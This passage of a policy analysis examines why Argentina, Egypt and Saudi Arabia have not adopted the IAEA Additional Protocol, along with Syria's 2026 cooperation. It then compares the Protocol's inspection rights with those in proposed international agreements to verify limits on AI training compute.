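Argentina may have more to gain than Brazil from accepting the Additional Protocol, because its nuclear industry depends more on exports. Kassenova argued in 2016 that a protocol would increase international confidence in that industry. Advisers to President Mauricio Macri, who took office in December 2015, thought signing would serve the country's interests. In March 2016 Grupo Convergencia, a group of Argentine academics and security specialists, replied that signing without Brazil would end the system the two countries had built over 25 years. Argentina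 preferred to decide jointly with Brazil and did not sign.

If Argentina alone accepted a protocol, ABACC could legally continue. The Quadripartite Agreement would stay in force, and Argentine and Brazilian inspectors could keep visiting each other's plants. But ABACC would be working in two countries with different obligations, and Brazil would become the only member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group without a protocol. Argentina would be putting pressure on its closest nuclear partner, even if unintentionally. According to La Nación's opinion article *Armas nucleares, fuente de tensión geopolítica*, Argentina has indicated that it will accept the protocol when Brazil is able to. This gives Brazil an effective veto over Argentina's decision.

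President Javier Milei's government has moved closer to the United States and wants Argentina's nuclear industry to earn more abroad. Its 2026 policy guidelines put high-value exports first among four aims for the sector (World Nuclear News, *Argentina sees exports as a key nuclear policy objective*). At the end of October 2026, Argentine officials met American officials and companies in South Korea to discuss uranium mining, fuel and small reactors (Ámbito, *Argentina y Estados Unidos profundizan la cooperación nuclear*). In November, the state company that runs Argentina's nuclear power plants agreed to provide engineering services to Canada's Candu Energy (Ámbito, *Nucleoeléctrica Argentina firmó un acuerdo con Candu Energy para exportar servicios nucleares*).

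These deals suggest that Argentina has lost little business by refusing the protocol. Suppliers' conditions mostly affect what a country can buy, whereas Argentina is trying to sell. A protocol might still help it win over a cautious customer or investor, but the government has not treated the lack of one as a serious obstacle.

Argentina's diplomacy has not changed much either. In the *Discurso del Sr. Ministro de Relaciones Exteriores, Comercio Internacional y Culto*, delivered at the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the foreign minister offered ABACC as a model for other regions and noted that Argentina was chairing the Nuclear Suppliers Group for the fifth time. He criticised Iran for its undeclared activities and sites but did not mention the Additional Protocol.

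On 12 May, in a committee of the same conference, Argentina (2026) asked for several changes to the draft final document. In a paragraph about the protocol, it wanted to add the word "voluntary" and replace "assurance" with the weaker "confidence", which the parties had agreed on in 2010. It also wanted to remove "as soon as possible" from an appeal to states to bring protocols into force, because the phrase seemed to set a time limit. Argentina accepted the appeal itself, as long as the appeal stayed next to the language about choice. It also asked for a paragraph on the value of regional inspection arrangements.

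### Replacing the American agreement

Argentina's nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States expires on 16 October 2027. US law requires such an agreement, called a "123 agreement" after Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, before American companies can export reactors or their most important components. The two governments signed the current agreement in February 1996, more than a year before the IAEA approved the model protocol.

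They discussed a replacement in Washington from 25 to 27 February 2026. El Litoral's *El Gobierno prepara la firma sobre un acuerdo de cooperación nuclear* reported in August that, according to the Argentine government, negotiators had finished the text at that meeting and hoped to sign it by the end of the year. No signing had been reported by late November. Once signed, the agreement must spend 90 days of continuous session before the US Congress and can then take effect unless Congress passes a joint resolution against it.

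The United States could have asked Argentina for a protocol, as it did with the United Arab Emirates in 2009. Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act requires a partner without nuclear weapons to have safeguards on all its nuclear material, which Argentina has, but the section's basic conditions do not include a protocol. Accounts of the February talks in Infobae and Río Negro's *Argentina y Estados Unidos fortalecen su alianza nuclear estratégica en Washington* mention export controls, support for stronger IAEA safeguards and interest in small reactors, but not the Additional Protocol. El Litoral does not mention it either.

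The new text is not public, so a protocol could still be among its terms. Argentina's objection in May to the words "as soon as possible" makes this less likely. A government that had promised Washington three months earlier to accept a protocol would have had little reason to object, unless it was protecting Brazil or defending the compromise of 2010. The United States has an unusually good opportunity to ask for a protocol, because Argentina wants American investment and needs a new agreement by October 2027. But such a demand would force Argentina to choose between moving ahead without Brazil and risking a gap in its nuclear trade with the United States.

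## Why Egypt declines, and what Saudi Arabia and Syria offered in 2026

Egypt has nothing like ABACC to offer in place of the Additional Protocol. It has defended its refusal largely by pointing to Israel, which has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Saudi Arabia has no protocol either, but in a 2026 agreement with the United States it accepted some of the inspection rights a protocol would grant. That year Syria's new government also let inspectors into places its predecessor had kept closed, apparently without signing a protocol.

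### Egypt's reasons

In October 2007 Egypt announced that it would build several nuclear power stations. In a speech that December, Foreign Minister Ahmed Aboul Gheit called the protocol "a voluntary instrument that cannot be imposed", Asharq Al-Awsat reported, and complained that some countries wanted to make it a condition of nuclear sales. He said developing countries faced constraints that went beyond the treaties and could leave them permanently dependent on developed countries for nuclear energy.

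His deputy, Ramzy Ezzedine Ramzy, delivered the speech. According to Daily News Egypt's *Egypt refuses to sign additional UN nuclear protocols for stricter inspections*, he contrasted Egypt with Israel, which had chosen to stay outside the treaty, and said Egypt would accept no additional commitment.

The comparison with Israel explains Egypt's refusal better than the legal argument does, since the legal argument shows only that Egypt is free to refuse. Egypt ratified the treaty in 1981 and must put all its nuclear material under safeguards, while Israel, which has not joined, accepts inspection only of particular items. A protocol would widen that difference, and Egypt would get nothing from Israel in return. In the negotiations of 1996 and 1997, Egypt asked for a protocol that applied to every state, but the Board let states outside the treaty choose which measures to accept.

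### The Middle East zone

Egypt has campaigned since 1974 for a zone free of nuclear weapons in the Middle East. Its claim became stronger in 1995, when members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote and adopted a resolution on the Middle East. The resolution called for a region free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, and for every state there to join the treaty and accept safeguards on all its nuclear facilities. Egypt regards the resolution as part of what was given in return for the extension, which Arab governments could not take back when the zone was not created.

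In a 2025 statement, Egypt described the dispute that followed. The treaty's 2010 review conference agreed that the UN Secretary-General and the resolution's three sponsors would convene a regional conference in 2012. The organisers postponed it indefinitely, and Egypt accused them of breaking their commitments. Arab states then turned to the UN General Assembly, which in 2018 asked the Secretary-General to convene a conference on the zone. That conference had met five times by November 2024. Israel attended none of these sessions, and the United States was the only nuclear-weapon state that did not send observers.

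Egypt pursues the same aim at the IAEA. In September 2025, 120 countries voted for Egypt's resolution on safeguards in the Middle East (Ahram Online, *IAEA General Conference adopts Egypt’s resolution on nuclear safeguards in Middle East*, 2025).

In its 2025 statement, Egypt asks Israel to join the treaty and accept "full-scope" safeguards, the older kind of agreement that Egypt already has. It does not mention the Additional Protocol. If Israel joined, inspectors would have to reconstruct years of past production, as they did in South Africa. Egypt would probably want them to have as much access as possible, and would then find it hard to refuse the same access itself. This suggests that Egypt is withholding its agreement to the protocol partly to gain leverage, and might not object to intrusive inspection if Israel accepted it too.

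### Egypt's unreported experiments

The IAEA investigated Egypt in 2004 for failing to report nuclear research, and disclosed this in February 2005. It called the reporting failures a "matter of concern". According to Daily News Egypt, the agency found that Egyptian scientists had done nuclear research over up to four decades, but had not enriched uranium or tried to develop weapons.

Inspectors in Egypt, unlike those in South Korea that year, had only the older safeguards agreement and whatever cooperation the government offered. Egypt can fairly say that the IAEA got its answers without a protocol, but the episode weakens Egypt's claim that a protocol would impose extra duties on a country that already complies. Because Egypt has no protocol, the IAEA's yearly conclusion about the country still covers only declared material.

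### What refusal has cost Egypt

In 2007 Egypt seemed likely to miss out on American help because of its position. Asharq Al-Awsat cited experts as saying that the United States might assist Egypt's programme if Egypt signed the protocol and gave up enrichment and reprocessing. Ramzy also complained that fuel exporters were setting such conditions. But Egypt already had offers of cooperation from China, Russia and Kazakhstan.

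Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom, is building four power reactors at El Dabaa on the Mediterranean coast. Rosatom prefers to sell reactors with fuel for their whole working life, according to the Arms Control Association (2026), so a buyer does not need its own enrichment plant or a separate fuel supplier.

Refusing the protocol therefore has not kept Egypt from getting reactors. It may have reduced the number of suppliers competing for the contract, weakening Egypt's position on price. It is harder to blame the refusal for construction at El Dabaa starting only in 2022, because Egypt also went through a revolution in 2011 and had to find the money.

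### What Saudi Arabia agreed to

Saudi Arabia has not yet fuelled its research reactor, and plans to build two large power reactors. Its energy minister said in 2023 that the country would develop the "entire nuclear fuel cycle", including enriched uranium for its own use and for export. The country had a small quantities protocol until 2024 and, according to the Arms Control Association, was slow to give it up. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, Saudi Arabia would "follow suit as soon as possible".

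The United States and Saudi Arabia negotiated over nuclear trade for more than ten years. Earlier talks stalled because Saudi Arabia would not accept the protocol or give up enrichment and reprocessing. One Saudi concern was that inspectors might visit sensitive government or cultural sites, according to an article in Just Security. In November 2025 the Trump administration told Congress that it would accept a separate safeguards agreement in place of the protocol. The two countries' energy ministers signed that agreement and a 123 agreement on nuclear trade in July 2026.

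The safeguards agreement borrows heavily from the protocol, but most of it applies only to "covered sites", where conversion, enrichment, fuel fabrication, reprocessing or related research takes place under the American deal. This limit is narrower than the one news reports usually describe, which is declared sites. Saudi Arabia could declare a plant it had built without American cooperation, and that plant would not be a covered site. The table follows the Arms Control Association's reading of the text.

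| Subject | Additional Protocol | US-Saudi safeguards agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Short-notice visits | Nuclear sites, other declared places, and any place the IAEA names if it has a question | Covered sites |
| Notice | 24 hours, or two hours on a site that inspectors are already visiting | The same |
| Environmental samples | At any place inspectors may visit | At covered sites |
| Equipment manufacturing | All work on the protocol's list | Work related to the American deal |
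| Uranium mines and mills | Location and output | Apparently nothing if Saudi Arabia works without the United States |
| Plans for the fuel cycle | Next ten years | Next ten years |
| If a visit leaves a question open | The IAEA may ask to go elsewhere | The two governments consult the IAEA about what to do |

Under the US-Saudi agreement, inspectors could get into almost any room at a covered enrichment plant about as quickly as they could under the protocol. They would have much less power if a satellite image showed a suspicious building in the desert. The IAEA could then consult the two governments or fall back on a special inspection, whereas the protocol would let it ask for an explanation and then a visit.

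Saudi Arabia already faces questions of this kind. The US government's public assessment of the deal mentions reports of an undeclared nuclear site near Al Uyaynah. Saudi Arabia declined to comment on those reports, and denied others that it had worked with China on a plant to turn uranium ore into concentrate. The Arms Control Association says there is no evidence that Saudi Arabia has violated the treaty, but the new agreement would do little to help the IAEA check either set of reports.

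The Just Security article had suggested, as a fallback, a bilateral arrangement that would let the IAEA investigate undeclared activities while easing Saudi worries about sensitive places. The signed agreement deals with those worries but does not seem to allow such investigations.

### The Director General's judgement

Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, supported the arrangement from the start. In September 2026 he said the protocol would be the "ideal setup", according to Geo News' *Saudi Arabia preparing to grant IAEA more intrusive powers* (2026). He added that the IAEA's powers over sensitive work such as enrichment would be "very, very similar" to those in a protocol.

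On 18 November he called the agreement "a very satisfactory outcome". The Times of Israel's *UN nuclear watchdog chief* quotes him as saying this description applied to "the specific agreement we have". He also said that many people considered the protocol the standard and that countries might conclude one later. The Board approved the safeguards text at the same meeting.

Grossi's praise is reasonable for the covered sites, where Saudi Arabia has accepted more than its comprehensive agreement requires. But he also told the Board that the IAEA would have access to "any sites" for conversion, enrichment, fuel fabrication and reprocessing, according to Gulf News' *UN watchdog welcomes safeguards in US-Saudi civilian nuclear agreement*. That is true of work under the American deal, but if Saudi Arabia built an enrichment plant with another partner, inspectors would have only their ordinary rights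 there.

Grossi was also running for UN Secretary-General, and the United States could veto his candidacy in the Security Council. This is a reason to rely more on the text of the agreement than on his description of it.

### The case for and against the deal

The Arms Control Association argues that the agreement guards mainly against diverting material from known plants, which was not enough in Iraq. It also fears that other buyers will ask for the same terms. Saudi Arabia could receive American enrichment technology without a protocol, although the suppliers' 2011 rule normally requires one for such sales.

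The agreement allows enrichment only after the two governments complete a two-year study and agree in writing. Any plant using American technology could then enrich uranium to 5 per cent, or up to 20 per cent after another study. Enriching uranium to 20 per cent takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade.

One proposal is a "black box" plant that Americans would build and run so that Saudi staff could not learn how the centrifuges work. Davenport (2026), in *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*, doubts that the United States could stop information from leaking or protect the plant in a war. She also cites a Wall Street Journal report that Saudi Arabia could enrich on its own or with another partner after ten years if the study did not support an American plant. The gap in the inspection terms would then matter more, because a plant built that way might not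 be a covered site.

Secretary of State Marco Rubio defended the deal by saying that Saudi Arabia could have turned to Russia or China. The United States was "not the only show in town", he said (ABC News, *Democrats propose bill to strike down controversial Saudi nuclear deal*, 2026). His argument is strong for reactors, which several countries sell, as El Dabaa shows, but weaker for enrichment plants. The Arms Control Association points out that Russia and China have not supplied Saudi Arabia with enrichment technology, and that both belong to the group that adopted the 2011 rule.

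The deal may still be better for inspection than the likely alternative, in which Saudi Arabia would have bought its reactors from Russia without a protocol and the IAEA would have had no extra rights. But this assumes that Saudi Arabia would never have accepted a protocol, and the United States stopped asking for one before it was clear whether Saudi Arabia would agree.

### The terms the Emirates accepted

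The United Arab Emirates accepted much stricter terms in its 2009 agreement with the United States. It agreed to the protocol and gave up enrichment and reprocessing on its own territory. American officials and legislators call this combination the "gold standard".

The Emirates mainly wanted reactors and were willing to buy their fuel abroad, while Saudi Arabia says it has uranium to develop and insists on its right to enrich. But a state with a protocol in force may still enrich uranium, as Japan does, so enrichment does not explain Saudi Arabia's refusal of the protocol. The United States could have dropped its demand on enrichment and kept its demand for the protocol.

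The market has also changed since 2009. The Trump administration saw other suppliers as a serious threat to American sales and wanted Saudi Arabia to buy American reactors. Saudi Arabia could therefore hold out for better terms, though getting them took years.

### Congressional review

The administration sent the agreement to Congress on 24 August 2026 for the same 90-day review that Argentina's new agreement will face. President Trump could veto a resolution against the deal, and Congress would then need two-thirds majorities to override him.

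Four House Democrats introduced a resolution of disapproval in September. Congress had never passed such a resolution against a nuclear cooperation agreement, according to The Straits Times' *US Democrats look to stop Trump's Saudi nuclear deal*. Eighteen senators, including two Republicans, asked the administration to publish two secret letters that accompany the deal. They said they knew of no precedent for withholding such letters, according to JNS's *House Dems introduce resolution to disapprove Saudi nuclear deal*.

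In July, Trump said the deal also depended on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, the 2020 agreements under which several Arab states recognised Israel. Saudi Arabia says it will recognise Israel only if there is a path to a Palestinian state, which Israel's prime minister rejects. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) predicted that the Saudis would wait for Trump to give way. The administration later submitted the agreement to Congress without the condition, although officials said Trump still insisted on it.

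In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. According to *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), published on 3 December by AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf states, the agreement was still expected to come into force later that month. The new Congress could use legislation, oversight and control of spending to make the agreement harder to carry out.

### Syria opens its sites

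In 2007 Israel bombed a building in Deir ez-Zor, in eastern Syria, that it said was a secret reactor. Syria levelled the site. It let inspectors visit in 2008, but not again for 18 years, and it never fully answered the IAEA's questions. In June 2011 the Board found that Syria had broken its safeguards agreement by secretly building a reactor, and reported the breach to the Security Council.

Progress came only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The new government agreed to cooperate, and in August 2026 Grossi watched workers dig up the remains of the reactor from under reinforced concrete. Inspectors also visited sites linked to making and storing the reactor's fuel, and to plans for reprocessing.

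They saw 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal at a site that Syria had never declared. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe* (2026) reports that 55 tonnes were in fuel rods. The total is more than seven times the IAEA's significant quantity for natural uranium, though Syria would have needed a working reactor and a reprocessing plant to turn the uranium into plutonium for a bomb.

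Syria also gave the IAEA design information and the inventory reports it had requested since 2011, according to Shafaq News' *Syria ends 15-year IAEA safeguards dispute* (2026). On 9 September the Board adopted by consensus a resolution from Egypt, Jordan, Morocco and Saudi Arabia that ended its finding of non-compliance. The uranium is now under IAEA supervision, and Syria has said it will stay in the country, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities*.

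None of these accounts says that Syria has signed an Additional Protocol. According to the Los Angeles Times, the resolution reminds Syria of its duties under the treaty and its safeguards agreement, and encourages it to keep cooperating. If Syria has signed nothing more, the access it gave in 2026 depended largely on the goodwill of its present government, as South Africa's openness did in the early 1990s.

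A protocol might not have uncovered Syria's programme earlier. Assad's government was already violating its basic safeguards agreement and would probably have refused visits under a protocol too. Inspectors also needed to know where to look, and Syrian officials led them to the second site in 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Syria no longer under UN nuclear watchdog probe*. But a protocol would have given the IAEA a clear right to ask about other places, and each refusal would have been a further violation.

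### Israel, nuclear options and the price of refusing

Israel's position outside the treaty best explains Egypt's refusal, because it fits what Egypt has said and done for decades. It alone does not explain refusal across the region, since Iraq, Morocco and the United Arab Emirates all brought protocols into force while Israel remained outside. Egypt has led the campaign for the zone, so it has more to lose by giving up a bargaining position. But holding out has gained Egypt little, since Israel has not joined the talks.

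Some analysts think governments in the region want to keep the option of building nuclear weapons. The evidence is strongest for Saudi Arabia, because of the crown prince's statements about Iran and the country's determination to enrich uranium. An expert at the Council on Foreign Relations says the American deal may amount to supporting this strategy. Iran's attacks on its neighbours in 2026 have probably made the option more attractive, as the Atlantic Council's *With a Saudi deal, the US begins ‘Plan C’ for nonproliferation* argues.

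But a government can keep a weapons option open with an enrichment plant that inspectors visit regularly, and a protocol would mainly hinder secret work. Saudi Arabia's refusal is therefore a reason for concern, but weak evidence that it plans to hide anything. Saudi Arabia could also be refusing because it worries about sensitive sites or does not want to accept more than it has to. There is even less evidence that Egypt wants a weapons option, since the IAEA found no enrichment or weapons purpose in its past research.

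Whatever their motives, Egypt and Saudi Arabia have been able to hold out partly because refusing has done them little lasting harm. Egypt is getting its reactors from Russia. Saudi Arabia's refusal helped to delay an American agreement for years, but then the United States dropped the demand. The Emirates accepted the same demand in 2009, but they had less reason to object, so their case does not prove that Saudi Arabia would have given in if the United States had kept insisting. It does suggest that a supplier's demand can work when the buyer wants the deal badly enough and does not expect better terms later.

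## The access that draft AI agreements ask for, compared with the protocol

Several researchers have proposed what inspectors might check under an AI agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full treaty text of fifteen articles. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of AI much more capable than people. The draft borrows openly from nuclear and chemical inspection. It would give inspectors more access than the Additional Protocol does in most respects, but its rule for searching suspected sites is weaker in one important way.

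### Why the proposals track chips

Most proposals limit the amount of calculation used to train an AI system, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Governments would ideally limit the system's abilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict those before training. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, accept that FLOP is an indirect measure of danger, but prefer it because tests of a finished model can miss dangers that nobody thought to test for.

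Developing a leading model also takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and hard to make. According to Scher and colleagues, the American company Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. The reasoning for focusing on chips resembles that of the negotiators of 1970, who built safeguards around nuclear material because it was the hardest part of a bomb to get.

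The comparison weakens over time. The IAEA's significant quantity of plutonium has stayed at 8 kilograms, but better methods have cut the computation needed for a given level of AI ability by about a factor of three each year. If that continued, a model that needed 2,700 chips today would need 100 in three years. The draft therefore restricts some AI research as well as the use of chips.

### What the draft would require

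The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than some developers were already using in 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need permission. To enforce these limits, the draft covers every group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

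Each state would have 120 days to find all such clusters on its territory and move them into declared facilities. Large data centres could stay where they are. The state would give a new Coalition Technical Body a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and connections, with serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days. Before moving any AI chips, it would give 14 days' notice and wait for approval.

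The draft would let inspectors stay permanently at the declared facilities, install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and rerun computations to check that the operator had described them honestly. If the Technical Body could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. The draft would also require monitoring of chip factories, so that inspectors could follow each new chip from production to installation.

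Anyone planning a training run above 10²² FLOP would have to show the Technical Body all the training code and data. Inspectors from both the United States and China would then have to approve the run in writing, on the spot.

### Searching suspected sites

The draft provides for "challenge inspections" of undeclared sites, an idea from the Chemical Weapons Convention. Any party can request one given credible information about dangerous AI work. Once the request is approved, the host state must open the site within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials from another party may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The protocol has no similar provision. One would have helped in Iraq, where a convoy carried the magnets out of the back of a camp while inspectors argued at the front.

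The draft's weak point is how inspections are approved. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. The draft instead requires the consensus of its own Executive Council, whose only members at first are the United States and China. As written, either country could veto an inspection on its own territory. The protocol lets the IAEA's staff request a visit without asking the Board.

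The draft limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country, and the inspected state must approve the inspectors. The convention also uses a special group of inspectors, whom its Director-General selects from the routine staff, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. But the chemical precedent shows only that governments will sign a challenge inspection clause, because by 2021, more than twenty years after the convention took effect, no state had requested such an inspection.

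Scher and colleagues partly make up for the veto by having the United States and China each run their own verification, using their intelligence services and everything the Technical Body collects. Either could find evidence of a violation without the other's consent, but would have no right to enter the building.

### Accounting for chip time

Two other reports deal with methods of verification rather than treaty wording. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think inspectors could start with simple methods, by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure that none leave. Checking what the chips do is harder. One method they describe is "compute accounting", in which an operator keeps a record of its chips' work and inspectors verify as much of it as they can. It resembles the IAEA's sum for missing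 nuclear material:

unverified chip-hours = chip-hours available − chip-hours verified

The operator passes if the unverified time is too short for a forbidden training run. This is a demanding test for a large data centre. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 281,000 chip-hours on H100s. A centre with 100,000 of them has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so the run would use about 0.4 per cent of that time. Inspectors would have to verify more than 99.6 per cent of the chips' time to rule out such a run, and an operator could spread it over several months or centres.

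They could make this easier by limiting the connections between chips. Training a large model requires chips to exchange far more data than answering users' questions does. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones to chips outside it. The groups could run existing models but could not efficiently train a large new one together.

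Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the task into checking that declared uses of chips follow the rules and checking that there are no undeclared ones. This is close to the IAEA's distinction between a correct declaration and a complete one. They propose six sources of evidence:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
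- sensors that measure, for example, power use
- whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

They think each could eventually verify compliance largely on its own. But the technical methods are not ready, and states could probably get around them until researchers solve a long list of problems. Whistleblowing and interviews need less preparation, but they depend on how many people know about a violation and whether those people will talk. The six methods are also meant for projects that use thousands of chips for months, so they might not work for clusters as small as those the treaty draft covers.

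### The terms side by side

| Subject | Additional Protocol | Scher and colleagues' draft | The two verification reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must be declared | Nuclear sites, mines, research, listed manufacturing and exports | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, chip transfers, and training runs above 10²² FLOP | The chips in each data centre and what they have run |
| Places open to inspectors | Nuclear sites, other declared places, and any place the IAEA names | Declared clusters, chip factories and suspected sites | Data centres and the chip supply chain |
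| Reason for access | None at places with nuclear material; elsewhere, a question or inconsistency | None at declared clusters; elsewhere, credible information and the Council's consensus | To show that too little chip time is unverified to hide a violation |
| Notice | 24 hours, or two hours on a site inspectors are already visiting | None at declared clusters, which inspectors monitor continuously; 24 hours at suspected sites | Little need for notice where cameras and sensors run continuously |
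| Protection of secrets | Managed access | Supervised access to code and data, which inspectors may not take away; less physical access at sensitive sites | Automated checks that do not reveal models, code or data |
| After a refusal | The state may offer an alternative at places without nuclear material; otherwise the Board can report it to the Security Council | Chips switched off, further restrictions, sanctions and, as a last resort, military action | Baker and colleagues suggest that other states could presume a violation |

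The draft goes furthest beyond nuclear practice in requiring permission for training runs. The IAEA checks what a state has done with its uranium, but the state does not need an inspector's approval to start a reactor. Under the draft, Chinese and American inspectors could stop training runs by companies from each other's countries.

The draft's trade rules are also stricter than the protocol's. The protocol leaves the IAEA to ask buyers about particular equipment sales. The draft requires prior approval for every transfer of AI chips, even within one country, and for international transfers both the sender and the receiver must deal with the Technical Body. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a similar system, a world register of chip production and sales that inspectors would compare with factory, customs and purchase records. Either system would provide the regular cross-check between buyer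 and seller that governments left out of the protocol.

The draft also applies to the leading powers, and it has no national security exclusion like the one in the American protocol. Military and intelligence data centres may get more automated monitoring and fewer visits by foreign inspectors, but the Technical Body must still be able to confirm that nobody is using them for forbidden training.

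Leaving would also be harder. A state would have to give a year's notice and, during that year, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it refused and there was credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence, the draft would allow other states to sabotage or bomb the facilities without the Executive Council's prior approval. The Council would review the action afterward, but its two original members could each veto a finding against themselves.

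Permanent monitoring has some precedent in nuclear inspection. Scher and colleagues cite IAEA figures of more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities. They also describe a gradual route to the full agreement, starting with limited declarations and voluntary exchanges of information. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an even slower route, which leaves trial inspections of data centres to the fifth phase and treats full inspection as a long-term goal.

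### Evidence left by a computation

Swipe samples taken in Seoul contained traces of plutonium work done fifteen years earlier, but a computation leaves no such residue. After a training run, the owner can delete the records and use the same chips for something permitted, so an inspector who arrives a month later may have no way to tell what the chips had been used for.

Inspectors therefore have to monitor the chips while they are running, which is why the AI proposals rely so heavily on cameras, sensors and permanent access. At a suspected site, the draft treats an undeclared cluster as a violation in itself, so inspectors need only establish that the chips are there. But chips are easier to remove than an enrichment plant, so the rule depends on searching departing vehicles.

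Inspectors can count chips and read their serial numbers, whereas any measurement of plutonium dissolved in a plant's pipes has some error. New chips should also be easier to track than uranium from a country's own mines, because so few factories can make them.

### Finding hidden data centres

The next table shows how the difficulty of finding a cluster changes with its size. The training times and estimates of detectability come from the draft, and the power figures are based on 700 watts per H100. Cooling and other equipment would add to these power figures.

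| H100-equivalent chips | Power used by the chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | How hard the cluster is to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 megawatts | About 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 7 megawatts | About 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 0.7 megawatts | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 70 kilowatts | 117 days | May be quite difficult |
| 16 | 11 kilowatts | 2 years | Difficult |

Satellite images can show the largest sites' buildings, substations and waste heat. A cluster of 16 chips uses so little power that it could run in an ordinary office building, but it would take two years to exceed the main limit. Clusters of around 1,000 chips are the hardest to deal with, since they might escape notice and could complete a forbidden run in less than two weeks. Under the draft's dispute procedure, a suspected state has up to five days to explain itself and, once the Council approves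 an inspection, another day to open the site. Even a prompt investigation could therefore take half as long as the run itself.

Several hidden clusters could also work together. Scher and Thiergart expect advances in training across distant sites to make this easier, so they prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres. This tracking would miss some chips already sold. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. The lower figure is enough for a hundred clusters of 1,000 chips.

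### Models that can be copied

If someone takes plutonium from a store, a stocktaking can reveal the loss. A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers that training has set. Someone can copy them without changing the original, so an inventory of models would not reveal the copying. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside a data centre and monitoring that centre closely.

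Inspectors also cannot recall models that developers have already published. By mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many of these were openly available. The draft lets people keep using these models but bans training them further with more than 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the limit for new models.

Late discovery is more serious for AI models than for nuclear material because models can be copied. Inspectors who find undeclared plutonium can seal it, as the IAEA did with Syria's uranium. If they find a forbidden model after it has been trained, they may never know whether they have found every copy. A state would still need chips to run the model at scale, so controlling chips would still help, but inspectors would then have to judge what each model was being used for. Scher and colleagues thought this task was easier to postpone because the models of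 August 2025 did not clearly seem able to speed up AI research much, though that judgement may already be out of date.

Secrets are harder to protect from inspectors in a data centre than in most nuclear plants. At Resende, inspectors could learn much of what they needed without seeing Brazil's centrifuges. In AI training, the code and data that show whether a run is allowed are also the company's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues propose that equipment trusted by both sides examine the code and data and report only whether the rules were followed. This would be a form of managed access, but nobody has yet shown that it can withstand a determined government.

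### How AI papers describe the IAEA

AI researchers often cite the IAEA as a precedent, and some of their descriptions overstate its powers. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) say that the IAEA can inspect states to make sure they are not secretly building nuclear facilities. Their case study does not mention the Additional Protocol, or that states may refuse it.

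Scher and colleagues mention the protocol, but say that states with comprehensive safeguards agreements allow complementary access, and that there are 144 such states. Complementary access comes from the protocol, and 182 states have comprehensive agreements. The figure of 144 matches the number of states with any protocol in force at the end of 2025, including the five nuclear-weapon states and India. The mistake obscures the fact that Brazil, Argentina and Egypt have comprehensive agreements but refuse the protocol.

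The draft also cites complementary access as a precedent for interviewing AI researchers. Inspectors do talk to staff during visits, but the protocol gives them no general right to question people. In September 2005, the IAEA asked Iran for access to individuals as a measure beyond what its safeguards agreement and the protocol required. The draft also cites the special inspection the IAEA demanded in North Korea, without mentioning that North Korea refused it.

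The draft says its Executive Council emulates "the NPT's Board of Governors". The Board belongs to the IAEA, not to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the difference in voting matters more than the wrong name. None of the Board's 35 members has a veto, so the Board could find North Korea in breach without North Korea's consent.

Accounts differ on how Iran's enrichment site at Natanz came to light. Wasil and colleagues credit the National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI), an exile opposition group, with exposing Iran's secret work in 2002, after which the IAEA inspected. But the bibliography of *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) lists an article called "NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz". The group could have been the first to speak publicly about a site that an intelligence service already knew about. In both versions the lead came from outside the IAEA,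 so the case is better evidence for the value of whistleblowers and intelligence than for inspectors' ability to find a hidden site themselves.

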